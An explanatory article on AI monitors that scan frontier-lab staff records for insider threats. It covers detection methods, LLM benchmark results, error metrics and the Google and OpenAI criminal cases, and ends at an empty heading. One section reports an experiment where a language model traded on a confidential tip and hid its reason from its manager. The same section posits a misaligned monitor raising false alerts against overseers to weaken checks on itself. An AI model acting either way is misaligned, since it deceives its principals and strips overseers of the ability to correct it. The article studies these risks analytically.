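# AI systems that watch the staff of frontier AI labs for insider threats

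## What insider-threat monitoring is

Insider-threat monitoring means searching an organisation's own records for signs that someone with legitimate access is stealing, leaking or damaging what the organisation wants to protect. The records include logins, file openings, emails, chat messages, print jobs and door-badge swipes. The practice is much older than current AI. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute began studying insider cases in 2001 and had more than 3,000 on file by the seventh edition of the institute's guide to the subject (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021).

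Besides source code and unpublished research, frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, must protect their model weights. These are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. An AI system, called the monitor, can do much of the work of searching records of staff activity for signs of insider threats. The monitor raises alerts, and an alert means only that a person or event needs human attention.

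### Who counts as an insider

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, in *Defining Insider Threats*, defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources, including contractors, repair staff and former employees. Britain's personnel-security authority used to reserve the word for people who exploit their access or intend to, but adopted the broad sense in 2023. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, object that this makes everyone an insider, and define an insider more narrowly as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. The broad sense works better for monitoring, because the software has to search everyone's records to find a few people, and calling someone an insider in this sense doesn't accuse them of anything. An insider threat is then the risk that an insider does harm through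 their access, deliberately or through carelessness.

A malicious insider causes harm intentionally. At an AI lab, this might be a researcher who copies model weights to a private drive and offers them to a rival. CISA attributes such acts to personal gain or grievance. An employee who leaks documents out of conscience does not clearly fit either motive, although CISA lists unauthorised disclosure as a harm alongside espionage and sabotage.

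Careless insiders cause harm without meaning to. Fortune (2026) reported in late March that Anthropic had exposed around 500,000 lines of internal source code in a release of Claude Code, its programming tool. The company blamed a packaging mistake and "human error". Days earlier, it had left close to 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft announcement of an unreleased model.

A compromised insider is someone whose account another person is using. For example, an attacker might phone a lab engineer, pose as the IT department, talk the engineer into approving a login, and then open research files under the engineer's name. Official guidance has begun to address AI's role in such deception. CISA revised its insider-threat guide on 9 September 2026, and according to Infosecurity Magazine, the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive people.

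Malice, mistakes and hijacked accounts can all look the same in the logs. Rex Booth, security chief of the software company SailPoint, says in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* that malice is very hard to tell from the other two when the credentials are valid. A monitor can often detect that something odd happened well before anyone can say who was at fault.

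### Data loss prevention

The older tools monitor the material itself. Data loss prevention is software that detects or blocks sensitive material leaving an organisation; Washington University in St. Louis' *Data Loss Prevention (DLP)* adds unauthorised use to the definition. Palo Alto Networks' *What Is DLP (Data Loss Prevention)?* describes software that first scans laptops, networks and cloud storage for sensitive files and labels each one by classification. It then inspects material that is being used or transferred. A content rule might look for a pattern, such as the fixed layout of a payment-card number or a password key. When the software finds a match, it may record the event, warn somebody or stop the transfer, depending on the label.

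Organisations also close whole channels through which data could leave. Gardner and colleagues recommend restricting USB drives, filtering websites, and having a manager and the data's owner approve each transfer to removable media before a designated colleague makes the copy. A lab could similarly block staff from emailing any file labelled "weights" or uploading it to outside cloud storage.

This works only on the channels the organisation monitors. Encrypted web traffic passes unread unless the organisation decrypts it. Thieves have long used printers and scanners, and photographing a screen with a phone doesn't involve the network. Content rules also match strings of text, so an employee who rewords a training method will probably get it past them.

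In one of the guide's cases, a financial analyst came into the office every Sunday and downloaded 20,000 mortgage applicants' records to a flash drive. The employer had disabled flash drives on nearly all its computers, but the analyst found the one it had missed. Colleagues noticed the Sunday visits but assumed the analyst was working hard. Over two years, the analyst sold the details of more than two million people.

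### User-behaviour analytics

User-behaviour analytics is software designed to catch activity like those Sunday visits. It uses some weeks or months of records to work out a baseline of each person's usual hours, files and download volume. It normally keeps another baseline for the person's peer group, meaning people with the same job title, department or office. It scores new activity by how far it differs from these baselines, and the highest scores become alerts.

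The baseline is hard to set. Gardner and colleagues warn that a short window can make a temporary surge look normal, while a long one may build ongoing misconduct into the baseline. The mortgage analyst would have been hard to catch using only the analyst's own history, because Sunday downloads were routine after a few months. Comparison with other analysts, who presumably didn't work on Sundays, would have been more effective.

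Google has used a more elaborate system since 2018. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) explains why the company wanted more than fixed rules and download counts. Rules detect known attacks precisely, but nobody can keep them current across a huge company. Download counts catch bulk theft, often after the fact, and miss the person who opens a single critical document.

Facade scores each event by comparing a description of the employee with a description of the document, database table or internal website involved. The employee's description covers job family, length of service, and the colleagues with whom that person attends meetings, exchanges code reviews or shares a manager or cost centre. The resource is described only by who else has been using it. A neural network turns each description into a list of numbers, and the distance between the two lists is the anomaly score.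 Google's engineers had too few real thefts to train on, so they paired one employee's description with another employee's file access at random and trained the network to tell these mismatches from genuine activity.

In theory this training makes the network rank events by a ratio, which statisticians call lift:

P(action and context together) / (P(action) × P(context))

In an invented example, hardware engineers account for 10 per cent of all document openings, and chip plans receive 1 per cent. If the two were unrelated, hardware engineers opening chip plans would make up 0.1 per cent of openings. The actual share is 0.9 per cent. The ratio of actual to expected share is 9, so the event is unremarkable and its score is low. For everyone else the ratio is about 0.11, so the score is high. A high score requires a mismatch between the person and the file, and neither a rarely opened document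 nor an unusual job is enough on its own.

The company tested Facade with fifteen employees who volunteered to spend two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. One of their four possible targets was AI research, including unpublished papers, source code and model weights. Kantchelian and colleagues report that the system can identify such attackers while wrongly flagging fewer than one user in 10,000 a day. This is a strong result on a real company's traffic, but the instructions favored Facade because it measures whether people look outside their own areas. A researcher who steals their own team's files would appear to be working normally.

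Facade also works from metadata alone. It ignores what a file contains, and even whether the employee viewed it or shared it.

### What a language model adds

A language model can read the content of messages. A message offering "the recipe we talked about" to an outside address contains no card number or label, but its meaning may be clear from the rest of the conversation.

It can also combine different kinds of records. Gardner and colleagues list forty sources that an insider-risk team could use, from chat logs and printer logs to travel reports and disciplinary records, and they acknowledge that combining them all is a serious technical problem. Failing to combine them can have serious consequences. In one of their cases, an employee switched off the antivirus software, installed malware, used it to get into a supervisor's computer and planted destructive code on a critical server. The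 employer didn't think any of these events, taken singly, was worth a closer look.

*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) simulates a company to test how well language models detect insider threats. Its staff include a negligent employee who leaves a password key in a code submission, a disgruntled one whose messages become negative and who reads other departments' tickets, and a malicious one who deliberately keeps a neutral tone. The malicious employee copies files to a folder one day, compresses them the next and moves the archive out the day after, so reviewing each day separately does not reveal the whole sequence.

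After linking the records, the model can write an explanation that cites them, which gives the human analyst much more to check than a bare anomaly score. But the explanation can be wrong about the person. In one of Flynt's scenarios, an attacker phones an employee and then logs in to that employee's account, so the login appears under the victim's name. The stronger of the ten models tested cleared the victim. The weaker ones spotted the attack but still misclassified the victim, which at a real company could lead to an investigation of the wrong person.

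Language models can also serve as anomaly detectors, scoring each day by how badly they predict its log. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, tested such detectors on simulated workplace records and found that the scores partly reflect who the worker is rather than what the worker did. The records included profile fields such as department and personality ratings. When Angdembay excluded those fields from the score, the main detector's ability to tell an insider's malicious days from the same person's ordinary ones improved from 0.684 to 0.851, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

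The same study tested explanations that point to patterns of activity inside the model rather than written verdicts. Removing five patterns that supposedly marked misuse changed the model's predictions, but no more on days of misuse than on normal days. So an explanation may identify a pattern the model uses without showing why a particular day stood out.

### Counting a monitor's errors

A false positive is an innocent person or event that the monitor flags. How much false positives matter depends on how many there are beside the real cases, and a small experiment gives convenient numbers. Gelman, Hastings and Kenley (2025), in *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*, gave language models 385 artificial log entries, of which four showed insider activity. These are the counts from one run of Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model that newer ones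 have long since replaced:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threat | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Innocent | 39 | 342 | 381 |
| Total | 43 | 342 | 385 |

- **Base rate** is the share of the watched people who really are malicious insiders. Log entries stand in for people here, and 4 of 385 is about 1 per cent.
- **Recall** is the share of real cases that the monitor flags: 4 of 4, or 100 per cent.
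- **False-positive rate** is the share of innocent people or events that it flags: 39 of 381, about 10 per cent.
- **Precision** is the share of alerts that are right: 4 of 43, about 9 per cent.

The false-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both involve the 39 false alarms. The false-positive rate looks tolerable because it divides them by all the innocent entries. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, which here is only one in ten, and it falls further as real insiders become rarer.

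Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, is close to useless here. Sonnet 3.7 scored 90 per cent, but as Gelman and colleagues recognise, a monitor that never flagged anyone would have scored 99 per cent and caught nobody. OpenAI's GPT-4o, given the same entries, also found all four threats but flagged 169 innocent entries in its first run, a precision of about 2 per cent. The perfect recall is weak evidence because it rests on four cases and Sonnet 3.7 had helped to generate the test material it judged.

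### Misaligned models and overseers

So far the monitor's mistakes have been ordinary errors. A model is misaligned if its behaviour serves ends its developers did not intend. Martin and Mercer cite an experiment in which a language model received a confidential tip about a share, traded on it although it had information that the company disapproved, and then hid the real reason from its manager. They doubt this was deceit in the human sense, but the definition of misalignment doesn't require such deceit, since it concerns what the model does.

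They also argue that an AI system with trusted access can itself be an insider, because their definition still holds if "person" is replaced with "entity". A monitor that can read all of a company's messages has about as much trusted access as any person or system there.

At a frontier lab, the people an insider-threat monitor watches include overseers, the staff who test, audit, monitor or restrain the lab's models. Overseers have a say in whether those models are retrained or switched off, so a misaligned monitor built on one of those models could weaken the checks on itself by raising a false alert against an overseer. A false alert against a bank clerk does not loosen control of the bank's fraud software, because the clerk has no say in whether the software is retrained or switched off.

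## Deciding whether a lab needs an AI monitor: the cases so far

Before a lab lets an AI system read its staff's messages and files, it needs some reason to think the system would catch people whom ordinary security misses. The two most detailed cases are criminal ones. In one, a Google engineer took AI trade secrets. In the other, OpenAI found a recording device in a conference room. In both, we can work out which traces the company already had and what finally led someone to look at them.

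### The Google engineer

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. In the original indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), US Department of Justice prosecutors describe how Ding pasted material from confidential documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google account. He did this from 21 May 2022 until May 2023. The Wire China reported in its coverage of the trial that he took 129 files on the first day and more than 14,000 pages in total. The government alleged that 2,425 of those pages contained trade secrets, mostly about AI chips and the systems that link thousands of them.

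Google's data loss prevention software logged certain transfers, and automated tools and human analysts reviewed badge and login records. The system was supposed to raise an alert if, for example, someone badged in at one location while logging in from another. Google also limited the trade secrets to staff whose jobs related to them, which included Ding. Prosecutors say that copying material into the Notes app helped him avoid immediate detection, presumably because a pasted copy doesn't carry the original file's label. The uploads also included 4,374 screenshots, which a text-matching rule can't check unless the software first extracts the words.

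The indictment doesn't mention Facade, Google's anomaly detector, which may have had little to detect because Ding was copying documents from his own field.

On about 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded another 66 files, to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. Some of the files contained information about employees, so security staff worried that he was planning to leave and take colleagues with him. On 8 December a senior investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video call. Ding was in China, where it was one in the morning, and Fuller later testified that the room was very dark and that Ding didn't seem to be in the office. Ding said he had no other job and wasn't looking for one, but two weeks earlier he had pitched his own start-up to investors in Beijing. He signed a statement that he had deleted all his copies of Google's non-public information, and Fuller closed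 the case.

Google's badge records for that day placed Ding in his US office. According to the indictment, as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024), a colleague had scanned Ding's badge on 4, 6 and 8 December and told Google that Ding had asked for this in order to appear to be at work.

Ding was exposed when somebody told Google's security staff about the Beijing pitch on 29 December. Investigators then searched his network history, found the earlier uploads, and watched the door footage that showed the colleague with the badge. Ding had resigned three days before the tip and had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. The FBI searched his home on 6 January.

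| Trace in Google's records | Date | Time until Google noticed |
|---|---|---|
| First uploads to a personal account | May 2022 | 19 months |
| Start-up's demonstration video, uploaded from the work laptop | August 2023 | 4 months |
| Upload of 66 files | December 2023 | 6 days at most |
| Colleague's first scan of Ding's badge | December 2023 | About 25 days |

An AI monitor could plausibly have helped with most of this. It could have read the PDFs and recognised the chip designs in them, even though the files were unlabelled. It could also have linked the PDFs to the start-up video and to the voice-changing program that prosecutors say Ding downloaded to his work laptop the day before a reference call in which he planned to impersonate a Google vice-president.

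But catching much of this didn't require AI. A simple rule about large uploads to personal accounts might have flagged 129 files in a day, and neither the indictment nor the trial report explains why nothing flagged them. The December failure had even less to do with detection, because Google had a correct alert about the right person but its investigator did not find the earlier uploads. A search three weeks later found them using logs that Google already had.

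Much of the evidence about Ding's plans came from messages that a monitor of staff records would not normally see. He discussed job offers and fundraising on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service. Without those messages, the uploads show that he copied documents but not why. His lawyers argued that the uploads were personal notes for remembering his own work, and prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone or opened them after uploading.

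The courts have also had trouble determining Ding's purpose. The US Department of Justice first charged him with four counts of trade-secret theft, then obtained a second indictment with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, meaning theft intended to benefit a foreign government. A jury convicted him of both crimes in January 2026. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out part of the verdict on 20 August. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge acquitted Ding of espionage but upheld the theft conviction, calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The US government has meanwhile treated the matter as serious.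 In October it imposed sanctions on his company and four Chinese investment entities, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

### The recording device at OpenAI

The OpenAI case hasn't come to trial, so the claims here about the accused are allegations. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on about 30 September 2026. Somebody had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port behind the television in an executive conference room. OpenAI concluded it had been there for about two days. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device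 to intercept spoken communications.

A physical search seems to have found the recorder in an OpenAI conference room. *How OpenAI Used AI to Detect Insider Threats* (Cross, 2026) attributes the discovery to a routine sweep by the company's counter-surveillance team. The sourcing is thin, and the same article also credits OpenAI's models with finding the device. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), OpenAI says it used the models after the discovery "to understand the device and where it had come from", and that this identified the employee who had planted it. The statement leaves out which records the models read and how much of the work people did.

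Some of the evidence also came from cameras. The room had no camera when the recorder was placed there, but footage from elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near the room about six times in September, although he was not authorized to use it. OpenAI then installed a camera inside, which the FBI says filmed him entering and checking behind the television.

A monitor might have raised the alarm earlier, because some of the alleged preparation passed through OpenAI's own systems. The complaint describes queries to a workplace productivity tool about building addresses, meeting rooms, and the rooms' capacities and calendars. According to a court filing reported in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), Alfozan also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and about which executives were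 likely to meet Saudi ministers. A language model could connect those queries with the repeated visits to a room he had no work reason to enter.

That combination looks much more damning once you know there was a recorder behind the television. Without that knowledge, it is an engineer asking about meeting rooms and a Saudi employee taking an interest in his company's dealings with Saudi Arabia. A monitor sensitive enough to flag this would probably flag many innocent people, some of them mainly because of where they come from.

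Other alleged preparation took place where the company could not see it. Prosecutors say Alfozan used his wife's chatbot account to research how to build a speech-triggered recorder and encrypt its memory card, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. A recorder that saves speech to a memory card also produces no file transfer for data loss prevention software to detect.

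It's also unclear what the recordings were for. Officials spoke of foreign threats when they announced the arrest, but the complaint does not detail what Alfozan might have wanted to do with the recordings. Prosecutors point to his contacts with Saudi officials and say the Saudi government booked one-way flights for the family. Judge Alex Tse granted release on a $1 million bond on 24 November and told the court, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now."

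The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not finished, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). The next day they asked the court to revoke Alfozan's release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives 3 December as the hearing date. OpenAI, which fired Alfozan, says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data.

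### What labs say and do about insiders

The labs seem to expect more such cases. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation from November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security since August 2025, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its staff. It told the newspaper that it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, but such monitoring could range from a few download rules to a language model that reads every employee's chats.

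In a filing with the US financial regulator before its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had been, and expected to remain, a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities". It also warned that governments and competitors could put pressure on people after they join. The filing is useful evidence of what the company worries about, but companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, and the warning about pressure on staff isn't a report that it has happened.

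A lot of the new security is physical. OpenAI has put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

OpenAI already uses AI to review its internal coding agents' sessions, which also record the work of the employees who use the agents. The company has a tool for tracing leaks as well.

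Some former OpenAI employees think the company was too slow to adopt basic security measures. According to the AsiaOne article, five people said staff had raised concerns with executives and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Their main complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could read the details of sensitive projects unrelated to their job. The repository's messiness may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search through it for them.

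OpenAI disputes part of this account, saying that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate, tightly controlled repositories and that the shared one doesn't contain model weights. According to one source, the executive in charge of an internal security drive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security infrastructure in August. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, blames competition for the earlier neglect and wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

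Except for DePue's, these accounts are anonymous, and most come from people who have left. Still, they describe excessive access. A monitor could watch thousands of people read code they don't need, but it would be simpler to stop them reading it. Researchers consulted for *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) drew a similar lesson from the recording device and called for tighter controls on employee access.

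### The case for an AI monitor

The best argument for a monitor starts with Ding, a poor thief who still went undetected for nineteen months. He uploaded files under his own name from his work laptop and advertised his Google experience on a stage in Beijing. A trained agent with a government's help would presumably do better. If Google's security took that long to find a "feeble" theft, its failure to find a competent one is very weak evidence that none has happened.

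Governments have good reason to recruit staff at AI companies, which hold technology that several states want, because recruiting an employee can be easier than breaking in from outside. In 2019, US prosecutors alleged that Twitter staff had looked up users' private information and passed it to Saudi Arabia (US Department of Justice, *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*). Background checks offer limited protection, because a person who is honest when hired can receive an offer or a threat years later. Ding had been at Google for about three years when a Beijing start-up offered him the post of chief technology officer.

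The volume of records is another reason to use an AI monitor. Fuller had 66 files and a video call as evidence. Google's logs also held hundreds of earlier uploads, a start-up's pitch video and a record of a badge moving around California while its owner was in China. A human investigator can't realistically assemble all of that for every employee who uploads something they shouldn't. A language model could at least attempt it for each alert, and could read the documents instead of just counting them.

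Speed also matters. Google received the tip nine days before Ding's flight. A lab could have much less time to stop a theft of model weights, because firing or prosecuting the thief won't recover a copy that has reached someone else's servers. A monitor that raises an alert during the copying is therefore far more useful than one that helps explain it afterwards, provided that somebody can act on the alert in time.

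### Why the known cases may not call for one

A sceptic can accept nearly all of that and still object that Google and OpenAI caught people without software that reads everyone's messages. A tip exposed Ding, and a sweep apparently found the recorder. Google's existing tools had even produced the right alert about Ding, but the company failed to make good use of it. More alerts would not have fixed that, and could have made it worse by leaving investigators less time for each one.

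The espionage argument also has less support in court than in press releases. The judge in Ding's case found that the evidence did not prove he meant to work with the Chinese government, and Alfozan faces no espionage charge. Neither case involved the theft of model weights, the loss that would best justify intrusive monitoring. The obvious remedy for Anthropic's accidental release of Claude Code's source, the most public embarrassment of the past year, would have been a check on the package before publication.

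This record is limited evidence, though. Tips and sweeps account for the known cases partly because they were the methods labs had. A theft that only an AI monitor could have spotted would not be on the list. The lack of such cases therefore can't show that monitors are unnecessary, but it isn't evidence for them either. If it were, any company could justify any amount of surveillance by claiming that it had undetected spies.

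A lab could run a model over its stored logs to get a better idea of whether it needs live monitoring. Ding's uploads sat in Google's logs for more than a year and a half. If other labs have had similar cases, a search of old transfers to personal accounts should find at least the clumsy ones.

The Google case is a fairly good argument for two limited uses of AI. One is to read what staff upload to personal accounts, since Ding's first year of copying set off no effective alarm. The other is to search a person's whole history once something specific has gone wrong, which Google failed to do in December 2023 and which OpenAI may have done after it found the recorder. Reading every employee's chats and emails all the time is a much bigger step, and the evidence for it is mostly a guess about spies more skilled than Ding, who would probably keep their plans out of the company chat.

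## How an AI monitor turns staff records into an alert

An AI monitor collects records of staff activity, sorts them by person and time, and learns what normal activity looks like. It then screens everyone, reviews the full record of anyone who stands out, and writes a verdict for a human analyst. A mistake at any of these steps can make the verdict wrong.

In OrgForge-IT, the simulated company built by Flynt, a malicious employee named Jax phones a colleague named Chris on day 19. Seventeen minutes later, somebody logs in to Chris's account from an unfamiliar Mac on a home internet connection. Jax has tricked Chris and taken over the account, while Chris keeps working from his usual devices. Eight of the ten language models in Flynt's test treated Chris as a suspect.

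### Collecting the records

The simulated company records logins, phone calls, file copying and code downloads. It also keeps emails, Slack messages, code submissions and work tickets. The monitor has 2,904 records from 51 days to search, and 106 of them are traces of misconduct by three employees.

Facade, Google's anomaly detector, trained on a year of logs. These held roughly ten trillion actions, which Kantchelian and colleagues cut to about ten billion, mainly by keeping one visit per person to each document or site in any two-hour period. They also dropped anything that more than 2,000 people opened in a day. Having a language model read even the reduced set would probably cost too much, so cheaper software has to filter out much of it first.

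A lab also has to decide whether the monitor reads content or only metadata (who did what and when). Metadata takes less computing to process and is less intrusive. Google limits the metadata further by leaving out private meetings, personal accounts and general browsing. The argument for reading content is that some leaks are obvious only from the words.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DMFI*, measured how much the text of emails and web pages helps a model detect insider threats. They fine-tuned existing language models (trained them further) on labelled examples from CERT, a widely used simulated dataset from Carnegie Mellon. One set of models read the text, and another read only summaries of what people did.

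With text alone, the system caught 93.2 per cent of malicious sessions and wrongly flagged 1.3 per cent of innocent ones. With actions alone, it caught 90.2 per cent and wrongly flagged 1.9 per cent. With both, it caught 92.9 per cent and wrongly flagged 0.9 per cent.

That seems to support reading content slightly, but it is very weak evidence about whether reading real staff chats would help, because most of the text in CERT is strings of unrelated words. In one of Kong and colleagues' examples, the suspicious web page consists of "spy bait bait distort evade". A model can learn from such text that "spy" is a bad sign.

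A lab could start with metadata and open a person's messages only after something else has drawn attention to that person. Flynt's pipeline works roughly this way. The screening step searches activity records, and the model gets someone's Slack history only after escalating that person.

### Joining records by person and time

Each system keeps its own log, so the monitor has to combine them. The usual method is to build one timeline per person, so that a late login appears next to the files copied ten minutes later. *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) compared this with grouping records by pairs of communicating computers, using data from a simulated network attack. Per-person timelines did better, but only about 36 per cent of their alerts were right. Flagging activity at random would have done about as well, because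 36 per cent of the activity in the data was malicious.

Per-person timelines also help get Chris into trouble. The strange login appears in his timeline because it used his account, while Jax's timeline shows only a phone call. To connect the login to the call, the monitor has to search across all staff for events that happened close together in time.

All ten models connected the phone call to the login, but OrgForge-IT makes this much easier than it would be at a real company. The login record already contains a field marking that a call came before it, and another giving the gap in minutes. Flynt's pipeline then sends both records to the model that reviews Chris.

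### One event or several

Judging each event on its own is fast, which matters if a lab wants to stop a transfer in progress. It also produces many false alarms, because the explanation for an odd event is often somewhere else in the record. As a control, Gelman and colleagues tested models on 385 log entries that contained no threats. Claude Sonnet 3.7 flagged 45 of them and GPT-4o flagged 177.

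Facade can score a single event or a week of activity. In Google's exercise with fifteen volunteer attackers, analysts would have found the top-ranked attack event by checking the highest-scoring three events in every million. But to find activity against three of the four targets, they would have had to check one event in 10,000, which at Google means thousands of checks a day. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore rank people by their last seven days of activity.

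To combine a person's scores for a week, Facade groups similar actions together, takes the highest score from each group and adds those up. A plain total of all the scores would make busy people look suspicious, and an average would hide one theft among hundreds of routine actions.

The monitor also ignores an odd action if several people with similar colleagues did something similar at about the same time, since they probably shared a work reason for it. For requests to internal websites, this rule cut the false-positive rate more than twentyfold at the strictest settings.

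A patient thief can still spread a theft over more than a week. Flynt's screening step also uses seven-day windows and looks for two warning signs within a single window. Jax spreads one theft over three days, so the steps of the theft can fall into different windows. The record of the last step includes the day the copying began, which a real log probably wouldn't.

Longer windows would help catch slow thefts like Linwei Ding's year of uploads at Google, but they take more computing power to process and contain more innocent oddities that a model could wrongly connect. A sensible compromise is to screen everyone on a short window and give the model the full history only when it reviews someone, as Flynt does.

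### Learning what is normal

A monitor can compare a person with the whole workforce, as well as with their own past and their peer group. The detectors that Angdembay tested learned from the records of many workers who had done nothing wrong. When Angdembay paired a day's activity with a different worker's profile, the fine-tuned model predicted the same actions less well, which raises the anomaly score. An employee could therefore look more suspicious than a colleague for doing the same thing.

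These detectors are usually scored by how often they rank a malicious day above an innocent one. In Angdembay's data, 99.5 per cent of those comparisons involved two different people, so a detector could score fairly well by picking out unusual people, without being much good at telling which of their days were malicious.

Comparing people with their own past avoids some of this. For each stretch of activity, Alghamdi and colleagues retrieved the three most similar stretches from the same person's history and showed them to the model. In one version of their system, this cut false alarms from 4,490 to 3,447, out of 5,161 innocent stretches, but recall also fell, from about 90 per cent to 73. The history seems to have made the system less likely to raise alerts in general, which doesn't necessarily make it more accurate.

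Chris's login history is his best defence. He normally logs in from the company network and approves the login on his phone, through a notification or a text message, but the strange session used a Mac and a one-time code. A company-wide rule would treat this as just a login from a new device on an outside network and count it against Chris, because he owns the account. Comparing the session with his own habits suggests that somebody else logged in.

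### Screening everyone

Flynt first ran each model on records from before any misconduct began, so every alert was false. Eight of the ten models flagged about 2 per cent of the staff, which for most of those models meant one person out of 48. Llama 4 Maverick flagged three people, and Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39.

The models then screened the records that contained the misconduct. Flynt scores this step and the final verdicts with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

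F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Most models escalated Jax, Chris, and a disgruntled employee named Tasha. The list included both real threats, so recall was 1. Only two of the three people were threats, so precision was 2/3 and F1 was 0.80.

| Model | Screening F1 | Verdict F1 | False-positive rate on clean records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral 2 123B | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.021 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.021 |
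| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.021 |
| Mistral Large 675B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.021 |
| GLM-5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.021 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.021 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.021 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.023 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.063 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.813 |

These scores leave out Jordan, the careless employee who exposes a password key, because one mistake can't meet a rule that requires two warning signs. Flynt's pipeline runs a separate scanner for exposed keys. This is a sensible fix, since requiring only one sign for everyone would flag many more innocent people. But it means that even a perfect score in the table covers only two guilty employees.

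Llama 3.3 70B reached the same verdict score as DeepSeek v3.2, but it escalated 41 people to do so, while DeepSeek escalated three. At a real company, Llama would have read nearly everyone's messages to reach that score.

Llama 3.3 70B also did badly in another study. *RedChronos* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that the Chinese social-media company Xiaohongshu uses to review security logs. The researchers gave several models the same prompt and the same CERT records. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 64 per cent of the harmless records, while DeepSeek-V3 flagged 2 per cent. Both models caught about 99 per cent of the malicious records, so a lab that compared only recall would have thought them equally good.

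### Reviewing one person and writing the verdict

When Flynt's pipeline escalates a person, it gives the model the full activity timeline, the Slack history and a list of the kinds of misconduct to look for. The model fills in a fixed form. It classifies the person as innocent, suspicious or a likely threat, lists the behaviours it found with the records that support them, recommends an action and gives a confidence level.

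Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 cleared Chris. Opus reasoned that the Mac and one-time code didn't match his usual devices or login method. It also took his normal Zoom and ticketing activity that day as a sign that somebody else was behind the strange session.

The other eight models had the same evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited Chris's other logins that day, all from a known device on the company network, but still classed him as suspicious. Mistral Large and GLM-5 called him a likely threat and listed social engineering among his behaviours, although Jax had used it on him.

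DeepSeek v3.2 labelled Chris a victim of social engineering but still classed him as suspicious. This may be partly because the form has no verdict for a hijacked account. The alert should have been about Chris's account, which somebody needs to lock, rather than about Chris himself. Adding "compromised account" as a fourth verdict would be easy to try.

This one simulated person accounts for the whole gap between verdict scores of 0.80 and 1.00. Flynt ran the two best models a second time on the same records, and they cleared Chris again. So the result is repeatable, but we don't know whether they would clear the next hijacked employee. The models date from early 2026 or before, and stronger ones might well do better.

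The wording of the form also matters. When Flynt replaced the list of behaviours with looser, conversational instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 23 labels of its own, which earned no credit because the scoring software accepted only exact matches. Under the same instructions, Opus's output correctly described Chris as a victim, but the software recorded the phone attack as missed. A lab that sorts its alerts by label could lose correct findings in the same way.

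At some companies, the verdict can also trigger action before a human analyst sees it. For serious incidents, Li and colleagues' system can cut off an employee's access to the internal network and then pass the case to the security team. This might have helped in Chris's case, although it would have locked him out along with the attacker.

### What the CERT results are worth

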